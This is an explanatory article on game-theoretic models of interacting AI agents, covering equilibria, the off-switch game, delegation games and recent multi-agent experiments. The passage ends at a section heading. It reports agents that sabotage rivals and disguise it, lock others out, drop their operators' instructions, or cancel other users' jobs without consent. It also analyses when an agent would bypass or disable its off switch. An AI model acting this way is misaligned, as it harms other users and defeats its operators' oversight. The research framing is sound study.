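# Game-theoretic models of interacting AI agents and the coalitions they form

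## The basic theory of games, players and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. It was developed in the 1940s and 1950s as a theory of human bargaining, competition and war, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. In this literature, an *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions to pursue a goal it has learned or been given. Its *operator* is the person or organisation it acts for.

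AI agents already bargain with one another over ordinary goods. In *Project Deal*, an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, employees in San Francisco offered their belongings in an office marketplace, and for one week AI models made every deal for them. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that 69 employees volunteered to take part, with $100 each.

In a made-up sale, Ana's agent is selling her bicycle and Ben's agent is buying it. Ana won't sell for less than $60, and Ben would pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both Ana and Ben better off, so the agents have $40 of gain to divide. Neither agent can work out its best offer without considering what the other will accept.

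In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern began from the difficulty of choosing well when the result also depends on other people's choices. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, controls everything that affects his satisfaction except things like the weather, which he can treat as a matter of odds, so he faces an ordinary maximization problem. A trader controls only part of what determines his result. Other people control the rest, and they are reasoning about him as he reasons about them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems".

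To describe such a situation as a game, we list the players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A *strategy* is a complete plan that covers every situation the player might face, such as opening at $70, going to $80 if refused, and never paying more than $100. A *payoff*, or utility, is a number that represents how much a player prefers an outcome. If a dollar saved counts as one unit, Ben's payoff from buying at $80 is 20.

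When the outcome is uncertain, players compare *expected utilities*, the averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ben's agent estimates that an offer of $70 has a 50% chance of being accepted and an offer of $80 has a 90% chance. The expected utility is 0.5 × 30 = 15 for the $70 offer and 0.9 × 20 = 18 for the $80 offer, so the agent should offer $80.

### The prisoner's dilemma

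Now suppose Ana and Ben each own a different volume of a two-volume novel and have read only that one. Each values the volume they own at 1, the unread one at 3, and the complete set at 5. Their agents agree to swap the books by post. Each agent must then send its owner's book or keep it, without seeing what the other does. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben's agent sends | Ben's agent keeps |
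| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana's agent sends** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana's agent keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom can confess or stay silent. Game theorists call the moves "cooperate" (here, send) and "defect" (here, keep). The four payoffs can be any numbers, as long as the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the lone cooperator's payoff (0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

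If Ben's agent sends, Ana's agent gets 5 by keeping and 3 by sending. If Ben's agent keeps, hers gets 1 by keeping and 0 by sending. One strategy *strictly dominates* another when it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do, as keeping does here. The same holds for Ben's agent, and each agent can work this out from its own payoffs alone.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual keeping is an equilibrium because an agent that switched to sending would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. No other outcome is an equilibrium, because switching to keeping would raise either agent's payoff from 3 to 5 under mutual sending, and a lone sender's from 0 to 1. Mutual keeping is therefore the game's only equilibrium, although both owners would prefer mutual sending.

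The agents have missed what economists call a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is such a change. An outcome that allows no Pareto improvement is Pareto optimal, but it may be unfair. The cell in which Ana gets both books and Ben gets none is also Pareto optimal, because any move away from it would leave Ana worse off.

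Players can fall into the trap without being greedy, because the payoffs measure whatever the players want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a group whose members each rationally pursue any goals may achieve those goals less well than if they had not done so. For example, two agents buying for different charities can face the payoffs in this table.

Some games have no equilibrium in which the players act predictably. Let a fraudster's agent put a fake in one of two listings while a marketplace's agent has time to inspect only one. Whichever of them the other can predict will lose, so the equilibrium has each choosing at random with equal odds. Such a plan is a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over ordinary ("pure") ones. If σⱼ(sⱼ) is the probability with which player j plays sⱼ, player i's expected payoff is

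Uᵢ(σ) = Σₛ uᵢ(s) · Πⱼ σⱼ(sⱼ),

the payoff from each combination s times the chance that it comes up, added over all combinations.

### Private information, shared signals and changing states

Ana's agent would not normally know what Ben can pay. John Harsanyi found a way to model this in 1967–68, as Roger Myerson recounts in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (1999). In a *Bayesian game*, chance first draws each player's private information, its "type", from probabilities that everyone knows, and each player sees only its own type. A strategy assigns an action to every type the player might have, and a Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in these strategies. Suppose Ben's limit is $100 or $70 with equal probability, and Ana's agent can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. At $69 it always sells and gains $9 over Ana's $60 minimum. At $99 it sells half the time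 and gains $39 when it does, an average of $19.50. It should therefore ask $99, even though this loses the sale when Ben's limit is $70 and both owners would have gained from a sale at $65.

If the seller can lower the price after a refusal, more sales go through, but later. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured this kind of loss by having language-model agents bargain over supply contracts with private information and comparing them with ideal Bayesian players. When the seller went first, the agents reached a deal in 99.4 per cent of negotiations but needed 2.99 rounds on average, compared with 1.50 for the benchmark. They captured 96.1 per cent of the available gain before any charge for delay and 65.8 per cent after it, while the benchmark captured 100 and 92.9 per cent. Most of the agents' loss therefore came from delay, and how much that matters to a firm depends on what a round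 of delay really costs it.

Agents can also act on a common signal. Suppose both want the same delivery slot and each can insist or give way. If both give way they get 6 each, if one insists it gets 7 and the other 2, and if both insist they get 0. A scheduler picks with equal probability among "both give way", "only Ana's agent insists" and "only Ben's agent insists", and tells each agent only its own part. An agent told to insist knows that the other was told to give way, so it expects 7 from insisting and 6 from giving way. An agent told to give way thinks the other equally likely to have heard either instruction, so it expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from giving way and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from insisting. Both obey, and each averages 5. Without the scheduler, in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each gives way two-thirds of the time and averages about 4.67. Robert Aumann introduced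 this idea in 1974 as *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over joint actions from which players receive private recommendations, such that no player gains by disobeying its own. The conditions are linear inequalities, and Myerson notes that they are often much easier to solve than those for a Nash equilibrium. A scheduler cannot help in the book swap, because keeping pays more there whatever the other agent has heard.

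Many interactions last for more than one round, and what the players do in one round affects what they face later. A *Markov game* models this as a tuple (N, S, (Aᵢ), P, (Rᵢ), γ). N is the set of players, S is the set of states, and Aᵢ is the set of actions open to player i. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′, and Rᵢ(s, a) is player i's payoff in that round. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Each player tries to maximise the expected sum of its discounted payoffs. Suppose two agents collect prices from one shop's website. Each round, an agent earns 2 by querying heavily and 1 by querying lightly, but if both query heavily, the shop blocks them permanently. Heavy querying dominates in a single round. Over many rounds with γ = 0.9, an agent whose rival always queries heavily gets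 a total of 2 if it also queries heavily, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 if it always queries lightly. So in equilibrium one agent queries heavily and gets 20 while the other queries lightly and gets 10, but the model does not determine which agent gets more.

### From 1944 to 1951

Von Neumann had published a theory of two-person *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, in 1928. The 1944 book made game theory a programme for the whole of economics. For three or more players it rested on coalitions, groups that coordinate their choices, and von Neumann and Morgenstern expected their role and size to be decisive throughout the subject. They took payoffs to be money that players could hand to one another freely. (Their derivation of expected utility from axioms about consistent preference came in the second edition, in 1947.)

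John Nash dropped both the zero-sum restriction and the free transfers. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined an equilibrium for any number of players and proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one, provided that players may randomise. The proof maps each combination of strategies to its best responses, the combinations in which every player does as well as it can against the others' original strategies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination is a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria, and the theorem gives no way to choose among them.

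Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a second proof that equilibria exist, defined dominance, and proposed analysing coalitions by writing the negotiation that leads to one as a series of moves in a larger game and finding that game's equilibria. Myerson ranks this proposal as high as the existence theorem. He illustrates it with a sale that the economist Richard Stone discussed in 1948, with one seller and two possible buyers, one willing to pay more and the other better informed about prices. Stone, following von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, treated buyers who joined forces as a single perfectly coordinated party, so he could not consider whether the informed buyer might mislead its partner. Nash's proposal allows for this by making what the buyers tell each other part of the game.

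### Agreements with and without an enforcer

*Cooperative* and *non-cooperative* game theory differ in whether players can make binding agreements. In cooperative theory they can, and Nash described its coalitions as ones "enforced by an umpire". Theorists can therefore set aside the bargaining process and ask what each coalition can secure and how its members might share it (the core and the Shapley value are well-known answers). Non-cooperative theory has no such enforcement, so an agreement holds only if each party does best by keeping it while the others keep it. The names are slightly misleading, since players can cooperate in both.

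Cooperative theory does not address how players reach an agreement or what makes them honour it, as Tagiew (2011) observes in *If more than Analytical Modeling is Needed to Predict Real Agents' Strategic Interaction*. In non-cooperative theory, breaking a deal has to carry a penalty, because promises alone do not change the payoffs. In the book swap, the marketplace could hold a deposit from each agent and take 2.5 from any that fails to send. Keeping would then yield 2.5 against a sender and −1.5 against a keeper, while sending would still yield 3 and 0. Sending would therefore dominate, as it would with any deposit above 2.

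For AI agents, somebody has to supply that deposit. A court can order Ana to pay damages because she owns property, but her agent has no property or liberty to lose, so a contract constrains it only as far as its operator, the platform or its own training makes it comply. That may be enough when two known customers trade on one well-run site. In Anthropic's marketplace the traders were colleagues, which probably removed much of the need for an umpire. It is much less clear that this is enough when the operator is anonymous, lives under another country's law, or doesn't know that its agent struck a side deal. Applying cooperative theory in such a case assumes an enforcer that nobody has shown to exist.

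### Language models as players

Most recent agents run on large language models, which are trained on text and act by producing text. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding et al., 2026) surveys research on groups of these agents and sorts it by players, strategies, payoffs and information. Of these four concepts, information is the easiest to apply to the agents. Either all the agents see the same state and history, or each has private observations, which makes the situation a Bayesian game.

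The players are the models, and the aims of those in a group may coincide, conflict or partly overlap. Hao and colleagues model partial overlap by writing an agent's payoff as α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a shared one. In the book swap, suppose the shared payoff is the average of Ana's and Ben's private payoffs. If both agents have an α above 0.6, keeping still dominates and the dilemma remains. If both have an α below 0.2, sending dominates. If both values lie between these thresholds, each agent does best to send when the other keeps and to keep when the other sends, so agents that give the shared payoff considerable weight can still conflict over which of them sends.

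Strategies are harder to specify, because a language-model agent's moves are all the messages it might write. A vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of a hundred pieces each. That number is finite, so Nash's theorem still applies to a negotiation of limited length, but nobody can list or search all the strategies. Chess also provably has an equilibrium, yet Tagiew notes that no theorist can say whether it is a win for White. He concludes that an equilibrium need not occur if even one player cannot solve the game. Hao and colleagues describe shrinking the game as one way around this problem. The LLM-Nash framework treats the choice of a reasoning prompt as the strategy, and its equilibria can differ from the classical ones.

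In the survey's models, each agent is assumed to have a payoff function and to maximise its expected value. Myerson has a good defence of making that assumption about people, even though they do not behave that way either. If we assume that an institution's members are rational and they still do badly, we can attribute the failure to the rules. The argument applies equally well to a marketplace of AI agents, and it is enough to justify the deposit in the book swap. It is a much weaker reason to expect a particular model to play the equilibrium. Ana, for example, never gave her agent a payoff function. She told it to get a good price for the bicycle, and what it pursues as a result may not be quite what she wants.

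## Agents that act for different operators

Ana can protect herself against an agent that pursues something slightly different from what she wants by keeping the power to switch it off. That works only if the agent doesn't disable the switch. An agent can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off, so it may have a reason to disable the switch even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give an agent a reason to leave the switch alone.

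### One operator and an off switch

The agent in their game wants whatever is good for its operator but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or describe the plan and wait for the operator to allow it or switch the agent off. Suppose Ana's agent could sell her bicycle tonight to a buyer who is leaving town. The sale is worth 10 to Ana if she no longer needs the bicycle and −10 if she needs it this week, and the agent puts the chances at 0.6 and 0.4. Selling without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. But Ana knows whether she needs the bicycle. If the agent waits, she allows a good sale and stops a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

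Let U be the plan's value to the operator and π(U) the probability that she allows a plan of that value. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

which is 6 − 2 = 4 for the bicycle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the operator always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which never lowers the expected payoff of somebody who can use it well. Ana's decision carries information because it depends on what the sale is worth to her. If she tossed a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the agent would do better to sell.

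Real operators make mistakes. If Ana decides wrongly with probability q, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 10 × q = 6 − 10q, which beats selling without asking only while q is below 0.4. More generally, if the agent thinks the plan is good with probability p (at least one half), waiting is better only while q is less than 1 − p. An agent that is 99% sure of its plan will bypass an operator who is wrong more than 1% of the time, and a completely certain agent will bypass one who makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing the operator is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

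They also considered an operator who errs less when more is at stake, with π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, Ana would misjudge the bicycle sale about 27% of the time but a plan worth plus or minus 50 less than 1% of the time. If people's mistakes follow this pattern, which the toddler example suggests they may not, an agent has most reason to defer on the decisions that matter most.

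*The Off-Switch Game* doesn't penalize asking, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain agent would wait for permission so often that it would be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the operator as sending the agent information about her preferences. It proves that if limits on computation, information or consistency keep her from always choosing the best option (bounded rationality), the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee this result, though. With q = 0.5, Ana's agent is as uncertain as before and still sells without asking. The agent's incentive to defer also weakens as it learns more about Ana, unless her error rate falls as well. These results assume that the agent already wants what is good for her. An agent that only wanted to complete sales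 would gain nothing from hearing that she objected.

The game has only one operator, but the book swap has two, Ana and Ben. Suppose each agent asks its owner before acting. Ana wants both volumes, so she tells her agent to keep her book, and Ben does the same. Both switches work perfectly, yet each owner gets a payoff of 1 when both could have had 3 by swapping.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates the two ways delegation can go wrong. A *control* problem arises when an agent doesn't act in line with its operator's preferences, and a *cooperation* problem arises when the agents fail to work well together. A *delegation game* (S, u, û) consists of the strategies S that the agents can choose, the payoffs u that the agents get from their choices, and the payoffs û that the operators get from the same choices.

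In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 for the autobahn or 2 for the beachfront road. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. In each pair of payoffs, the first car's comes first.

| Cars' payoffs | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
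| --- | --- | --- |
| **First car: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The autobahn is the dominant choice for each car, so both take it and each gets 3. The highest possible average is 4, with one car on each road. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish this *maximal welfare* from *ideal welfare*, the average if every player got its favourite outcome at once. Ideal welfare here is 6, which no combination of routes achieves.

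The first passenger, however, prefers the beachfront. Using made-up numbers, suppose she values the beachfront at 6 and the autobahn at 2, with the same congestion penalties, and the second passenger's payoffs match his car's.

| Passengers' payoffs | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First car: autobahn** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 6, 6 | 4, 0 |

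The cars' equilibrium gives the passengers an average of 1. They could both have had 6.

*Individual alignment* (IA) measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its operator's. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves preferences unchanged, so each payoff list has to be put on a common scale first. Sourbut and colleagues subtract a central value c and divide by the size m of what is left. In their experiments, c is the average payoff over all outcomes and m is the square root of the sum of squares. Writing ν for a list on the common scale,

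IAᵢ = 1 − ½ · m(ûᵢν − uᵢν).

A value of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means exactly opposite ones. The second car scores 1 and the first car about 0.16.

*Individual capability* (IC) measures how well an agent pursues its own payoffs. It is the position of the agent's payoff on a scale from the worst (0) to the best (1) it could get, given what the others do. An agent that always plays a best response scores 1, as both cars do on the autobahn. A car that took the beachfront 20% of the time through faulty calculation would score 0.8.

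*Collective alignment* (CA) compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares about the whole group:

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ) · m(μ − uᵢν), where μ = Σᵢ (uᵢ − cᵢ) / Σᵢ mᵢ.

Here mᵢ is the size of agent i's payoff differences, so agents with more at stake get more weight. The score is 1 when all the agents have the same preferences and 0 when their payoffs cancel out, as in a zero-sum game. The two cars score about 0.35.

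*Collective capability* (CC) measures how far the agents can get beyond what they would achieve by each acting for itself. Let w₀ be the average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium, w* the maximal welfare, and w_ε the worst average that could result given the agents' individual mistakes. Then CC is the number δ for which the agents reach at least

w_ε + δ(w* − w₀).

With error-free cars, w_ε and w₀ are both 3 and w* is 4. The cars score 0 if they both take the autobahn and 1 if they toss a coin for it and stick to the result. The score doesn't depend on what makes them stick to it, which could be binding commitments, a social norm or an institution.

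The example shows why it helps to keep the measures separate. If the first car had its passenger's preferences, the beachfront would be its dominant choice, and both passengers would get 6 even if the cars didn't cooperate. If the cars instead kept their present goals but learned to cooperate perfectly, they would be indifferent about which car took the beachfront, and the passengers would get an average of either 6 or 2.

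### Why obedient agents can still leave their operators badly off

In the book swap, each agent has exactly its owner's preferences and plays a best response, so control is perfect. Sourbut and colleagues measure the loss as how far welfare falls below its maximum, divided by the difference between the ideal and the worst possible welfare. In the book swap, this is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. If mutual sending were worth 4.99 and mutual keeping 0.01, it would be 0.996. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 1 even in a game with two players, two strategies each and one equilibrium.

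Agents with similar goals may still fail to cooperate. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant gets $2 extra and the higher one loses $2. Both would get $100 by claiming $100, but an agent that claims $99 against $100 gets $101. Each agent has the same incentive to claim $1 less at every pair of equal claims above $2, so the only equilibrium pays $2 each. The agents' goals are very similar, with a collective alignment above 0.9, but they still lose almost all of the available gain. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, in one family of games, collective alignment and the share of the available gain that is lost both approach 1.

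Even adding perfect collective capability doesn't guarantee the highest average payoff for the operators. Suppose a delivery slot is worth 5 to Ana and 8 to Ben. If Ana's agent counts in units half as large, the slot is worth 10 to it, although it has the same preferences as Ana. Two perfectly cooperative agents that maximise their own average payoff will then give the slot to Ana. In this case, the theory guarantees only that the outcome is Pareto optimal for the operators. Guaranteeing the highest average as well requires the ratio of an agent's payoffs to its operator's to be the same for every agent. Somebody therefore has to decide how much a gain to Ana counts against a gain to Ben, and merging operators' goals into one raises the same difficulty.

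The main theorem puts an upper limit on the operators' loss. If ŵ* is the best average available to them and ŵ(σ) is what they get from the agents' play σ, then

ŵ* − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R(σ).

The first term is the possible loss from misaligned agents. Here n is the number of operators, m̂ᵢ is the size of operator i's payoff differences, and K is a constant that depends on how distance is measured. In the bracket, w₀ − w_ε is the loss from individual mistakes, and the rest is the loss from failed cooperation. The factor r* converts agents' payoffs into operators' payoffs. The remainder R(σ) can be made zero if one conversion rate fits everybody or the agents' preferences are identical. A separate bound, (K Σᵢ mᵢ / n)(1 − CA), limits how far maximal welfare can fall below the ideal.

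An agent's mistakes can matter much more in this setting than when it works alone. Sourbut and colleagues show that for any error rate, however small, there is a game in which perfect players reach the ideal outcome but slightly imperfect ones can end up near the worst. Many games are less sensitive to errors.

They conclude that control and cooperation are both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes, which is too strong if taken literally. Once the first car has the right goal, the passengers reach their ideal with a collective capability of zero, and the delivery slot can go to the wrong person even when every agent scores perfectly on alignment and capability. Their simulations give some support to the weaker claim that control and cooperation tend to help. They varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each at every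 step. The operators' average payoff rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability. The same general pattern appeared in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the bounds became looser.

A second set of simulations estimated the measures from partial observations of 100 random games. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because an observer who sees enough payoffs can compare them directly. To judge capability, the observer also needs to know what the agents could have achieved.

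These were randomly generated payoff tables and involved no AI agents. The model also gives each operator exactly one agent and lets only the agents act, so Ana can't switch hers off. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* examines a case the model leaves out, in which a single assistant serves a whole team. Developers have mostly built assistants for one user at a time, and a shared one has to handle private information, differences in authority and conflicting aims.

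### Several users with one agent each

For agents that trade real goods, one part of individual alignment is fairly easy to measure: how well an agent knows its person's preferences. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then traded for each of them. The employees also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their people. This fits the simulations, in which alignment mattered more than capability, although a friendly book exchange gives agents little reason for conflict.

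Cooperation is harder to isolate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent that serves every user (a coordinator) with a team that has one agent per user, giving both the same requests. The study, done through the Anthropic Fellows Program, used up to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, normally with 20 runs of each arrangement. Across four environments, the users share a budget for AI tokens, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Current models could handle each request separately, but the users couldn't all get everything they wanted.

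In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the overnight budget is 100 million. Each agent knows its own user's deadlines and what will happen if a job isn't done, and can start, shrink or cancel jobs. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible value. In the clinic scenario, a run succeeds for an urgent patient if an agent books that patient in time and finds a new appointment for anyone whose slot it takes. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Sonnet 5, with agents that could message one another.

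| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Code queue | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | 95.3%, 91.8% |

In the fourth environment, one user makes a particular request about a group order or booking, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

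Many agents in the token-budget environment did nothing, although the book swap might suggest that they would fail by taking too much. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, one of the two OpenAI models, it fell from 82% to 25%. Adding an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own improved the score at every team size. This worked best when the added agent was instructed to rank jobs by value, which suggests that no agent had been taking responsibility for the budget as a whole.

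The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group of agents can therefore score high while treating some users' jobs in ways those users would object to. A user with unimportant jobs may reasonably prefer her own agent to a coordinator that would put her jobs last.

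The clinic's failures had more to do with how each agent treated its own patient. When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they had often booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. In 80% of the missed cases where a patient's details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Teams did much better when every agent was instructed to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Only the teams received these instructions, so the table doesn't show that they would do better than an equally well-instructed coordinator. Messaging didn't always help, as Opus 5 teams that could read shared patient notes but not send messages succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams with messaging.

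In group orders, agents failed to honour the user's request largely because of timing. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order, but it had the message in view when it committed in only 47–67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of the reruns and Sonnet 5 teams in 62.3%, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% when the cases were rerun unchanged. Letting only a team leader check out made almost no difference.

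A payoff table would have predicted little of this, because it assumes that players act and know their available moves. The coordinator also saw all the requests, so its advantage comes partly from information and only partly from having no rival agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment without the conflict of interest, in which groups of four agents shared the goal of choosing the better of two options, but each agent had some facts that the others lacked. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and the other models' groups only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so sharing a goal did not ensure that the agents got their facts across to one another.

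Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, which leaves out the three code-queue scenarios. Running each scenario once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which will limit who can use it. The interference figures are less reliable than the outcome scores. Software computed all the scores, but the interference figures depend on Claude models' judgments of whether an agent had consented to losing a job, and nobody checked those judgments against human ones.

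### Three agents with incompatible tasks

The users in those scenarios could all have gained from a sensible compromise. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents tasks that couldn't all succeed. Each had to rewrite the same program, on the same machine, in a different programming language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. In each run, all three agents used the same Claude model. Anthropic did 120 runs per model and observed each run for four hours.

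With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all of them agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended in a lockout or the conflict never ended.

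A Bayesian game gives each player a list of the other players and probabilities for what they want, but these agents started with neither. They wrongly assumed that the others were hostile, and their attacks then gave the others good reason to believe the same of them. Many of the truces began when an agent realised that its opponents were only following different instructions. The agents then removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. Asking a human is also the third option in the off-switch game, and it makes sense in both cases because the agent is uncertain what the human wants. An agent told to use one language doesn't know whether its operator would still want that if it meant wrecking a colleague's work.

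In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute with a contest to see which version of the program ran best. Suppose a finished rewrite is worth 9 to its operator and an endless fight is worth nothing. A fair contest then gives each operator an expected 3. The agent assigned the language Rust proposed criteria that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. If those criteria raised its chance of winning to 60% and the other two agents split the rest equally, their operators would still expect 1.8 each, so those agents would do better to accept the slanted contest than to keep fighting. The losing agents did give up the codebase. This was successful cooperation, but it was also, at least formally, a failure of control, because they abandoned their operators' instructions without permission.

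The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models often locked the others out before reaching a settlement, and that their greater skill let them take forceful action more quickly. This is good evidence for treating capability and cooperation separately, as Sourbut and colleagues do. We can't infer from these runs how often the three agents would reach a truce if they ran on different companies' models, or if their operators were competitors with no shared colleague to appeal to. Cooperation among agents can also be bad for outsiders, as when sellers' agents cooperate to keep prices up.

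### Bargaining on someone else's behalf

When two agents haggle over a price, every dollar one operator gains comes from the other, so each operator has a direct interest in how hard her agent bargains. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a Yale comparison of five leading models, meant to find out which gets the better deal when two agents bargain and why. Yale did not name the models or the winner in its announcement.

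Other studies do describe differences between models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also had five models bargain with one another, all from 2025 or earlier, judging by their version names. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 first asked for 3.04 times its cost, while the others asked for about twice theirs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly, bargained for 7.07 rounds on average and captured a large share of the gain. *PieArena* (2026), which draws on more than 25,000 negotiations between agents and 167 sessions with people at a business school, reports that the best agents negotiate about as well as MBA students.

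It is less clear that a better model gets its operator a better price, but it did in Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace for employees' belongings. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that, for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the experiment's four runs, sellers represented by the larger model, Opus, received $2.68 more on average, and buyers it represented paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer got the same broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when the smaller model, Haiku, did.

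*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the study of supply contracts, found contrary evidence. The most capable buyer, GPT-5.2, left more of the gain to the seller than smaller models did. When the retail price rose from 60 to 120, which enlarged the gain, GPT-5.2's share stayed fairly stable. The study attributes the stable share to a habit from training, arguing that a rational buyer would push harder with more at stake. But the stable share is weaker evidence than the study suggests, because rational players' shares don't depend on the size of the gain in the standard model of alternating offers, where each round of delay destroys a fixed proportion of it. Whatever the cause, the agent behaved as if it gave some weight to the seller's interests. If its operator wanted the lowest price, that would lower its individual alignment, however capable it was.

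Operators can respond by choosing different agents, a step that Sourbut and colleagues set aside. Suppose the average effects in Project Deal simply add up, and that the larger model costs each side $1 more per sale. Whichever model the other side uses, a seller who upgrades gains $2.68 − $1 = $1.68 and a buyer who upgrades gains $1.45, so each should upgrade. But if both do, the seller ends up $0.77 worse off than if neither had, and the buyer $1.23 worse off. The operators therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in choosing their agents, before the agents interact.

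## Many users guided by the same model

If operators keep upgrading to whichever model bargains best, many of them will end up with the same one. Suppose a thousand pairs of people are swapping two-volume novels, as Ana and Ben did, and one AI system tells most of them whether to send or keep. A payoff table would list 2,000 players, although one system makes most of the choices. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats that system as the player and calls it a *guidance provider*, a single AI system whose instructions many users follow. The users may be people who consult a chatbot or software agents that run on the model.

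### The guidance-provider model

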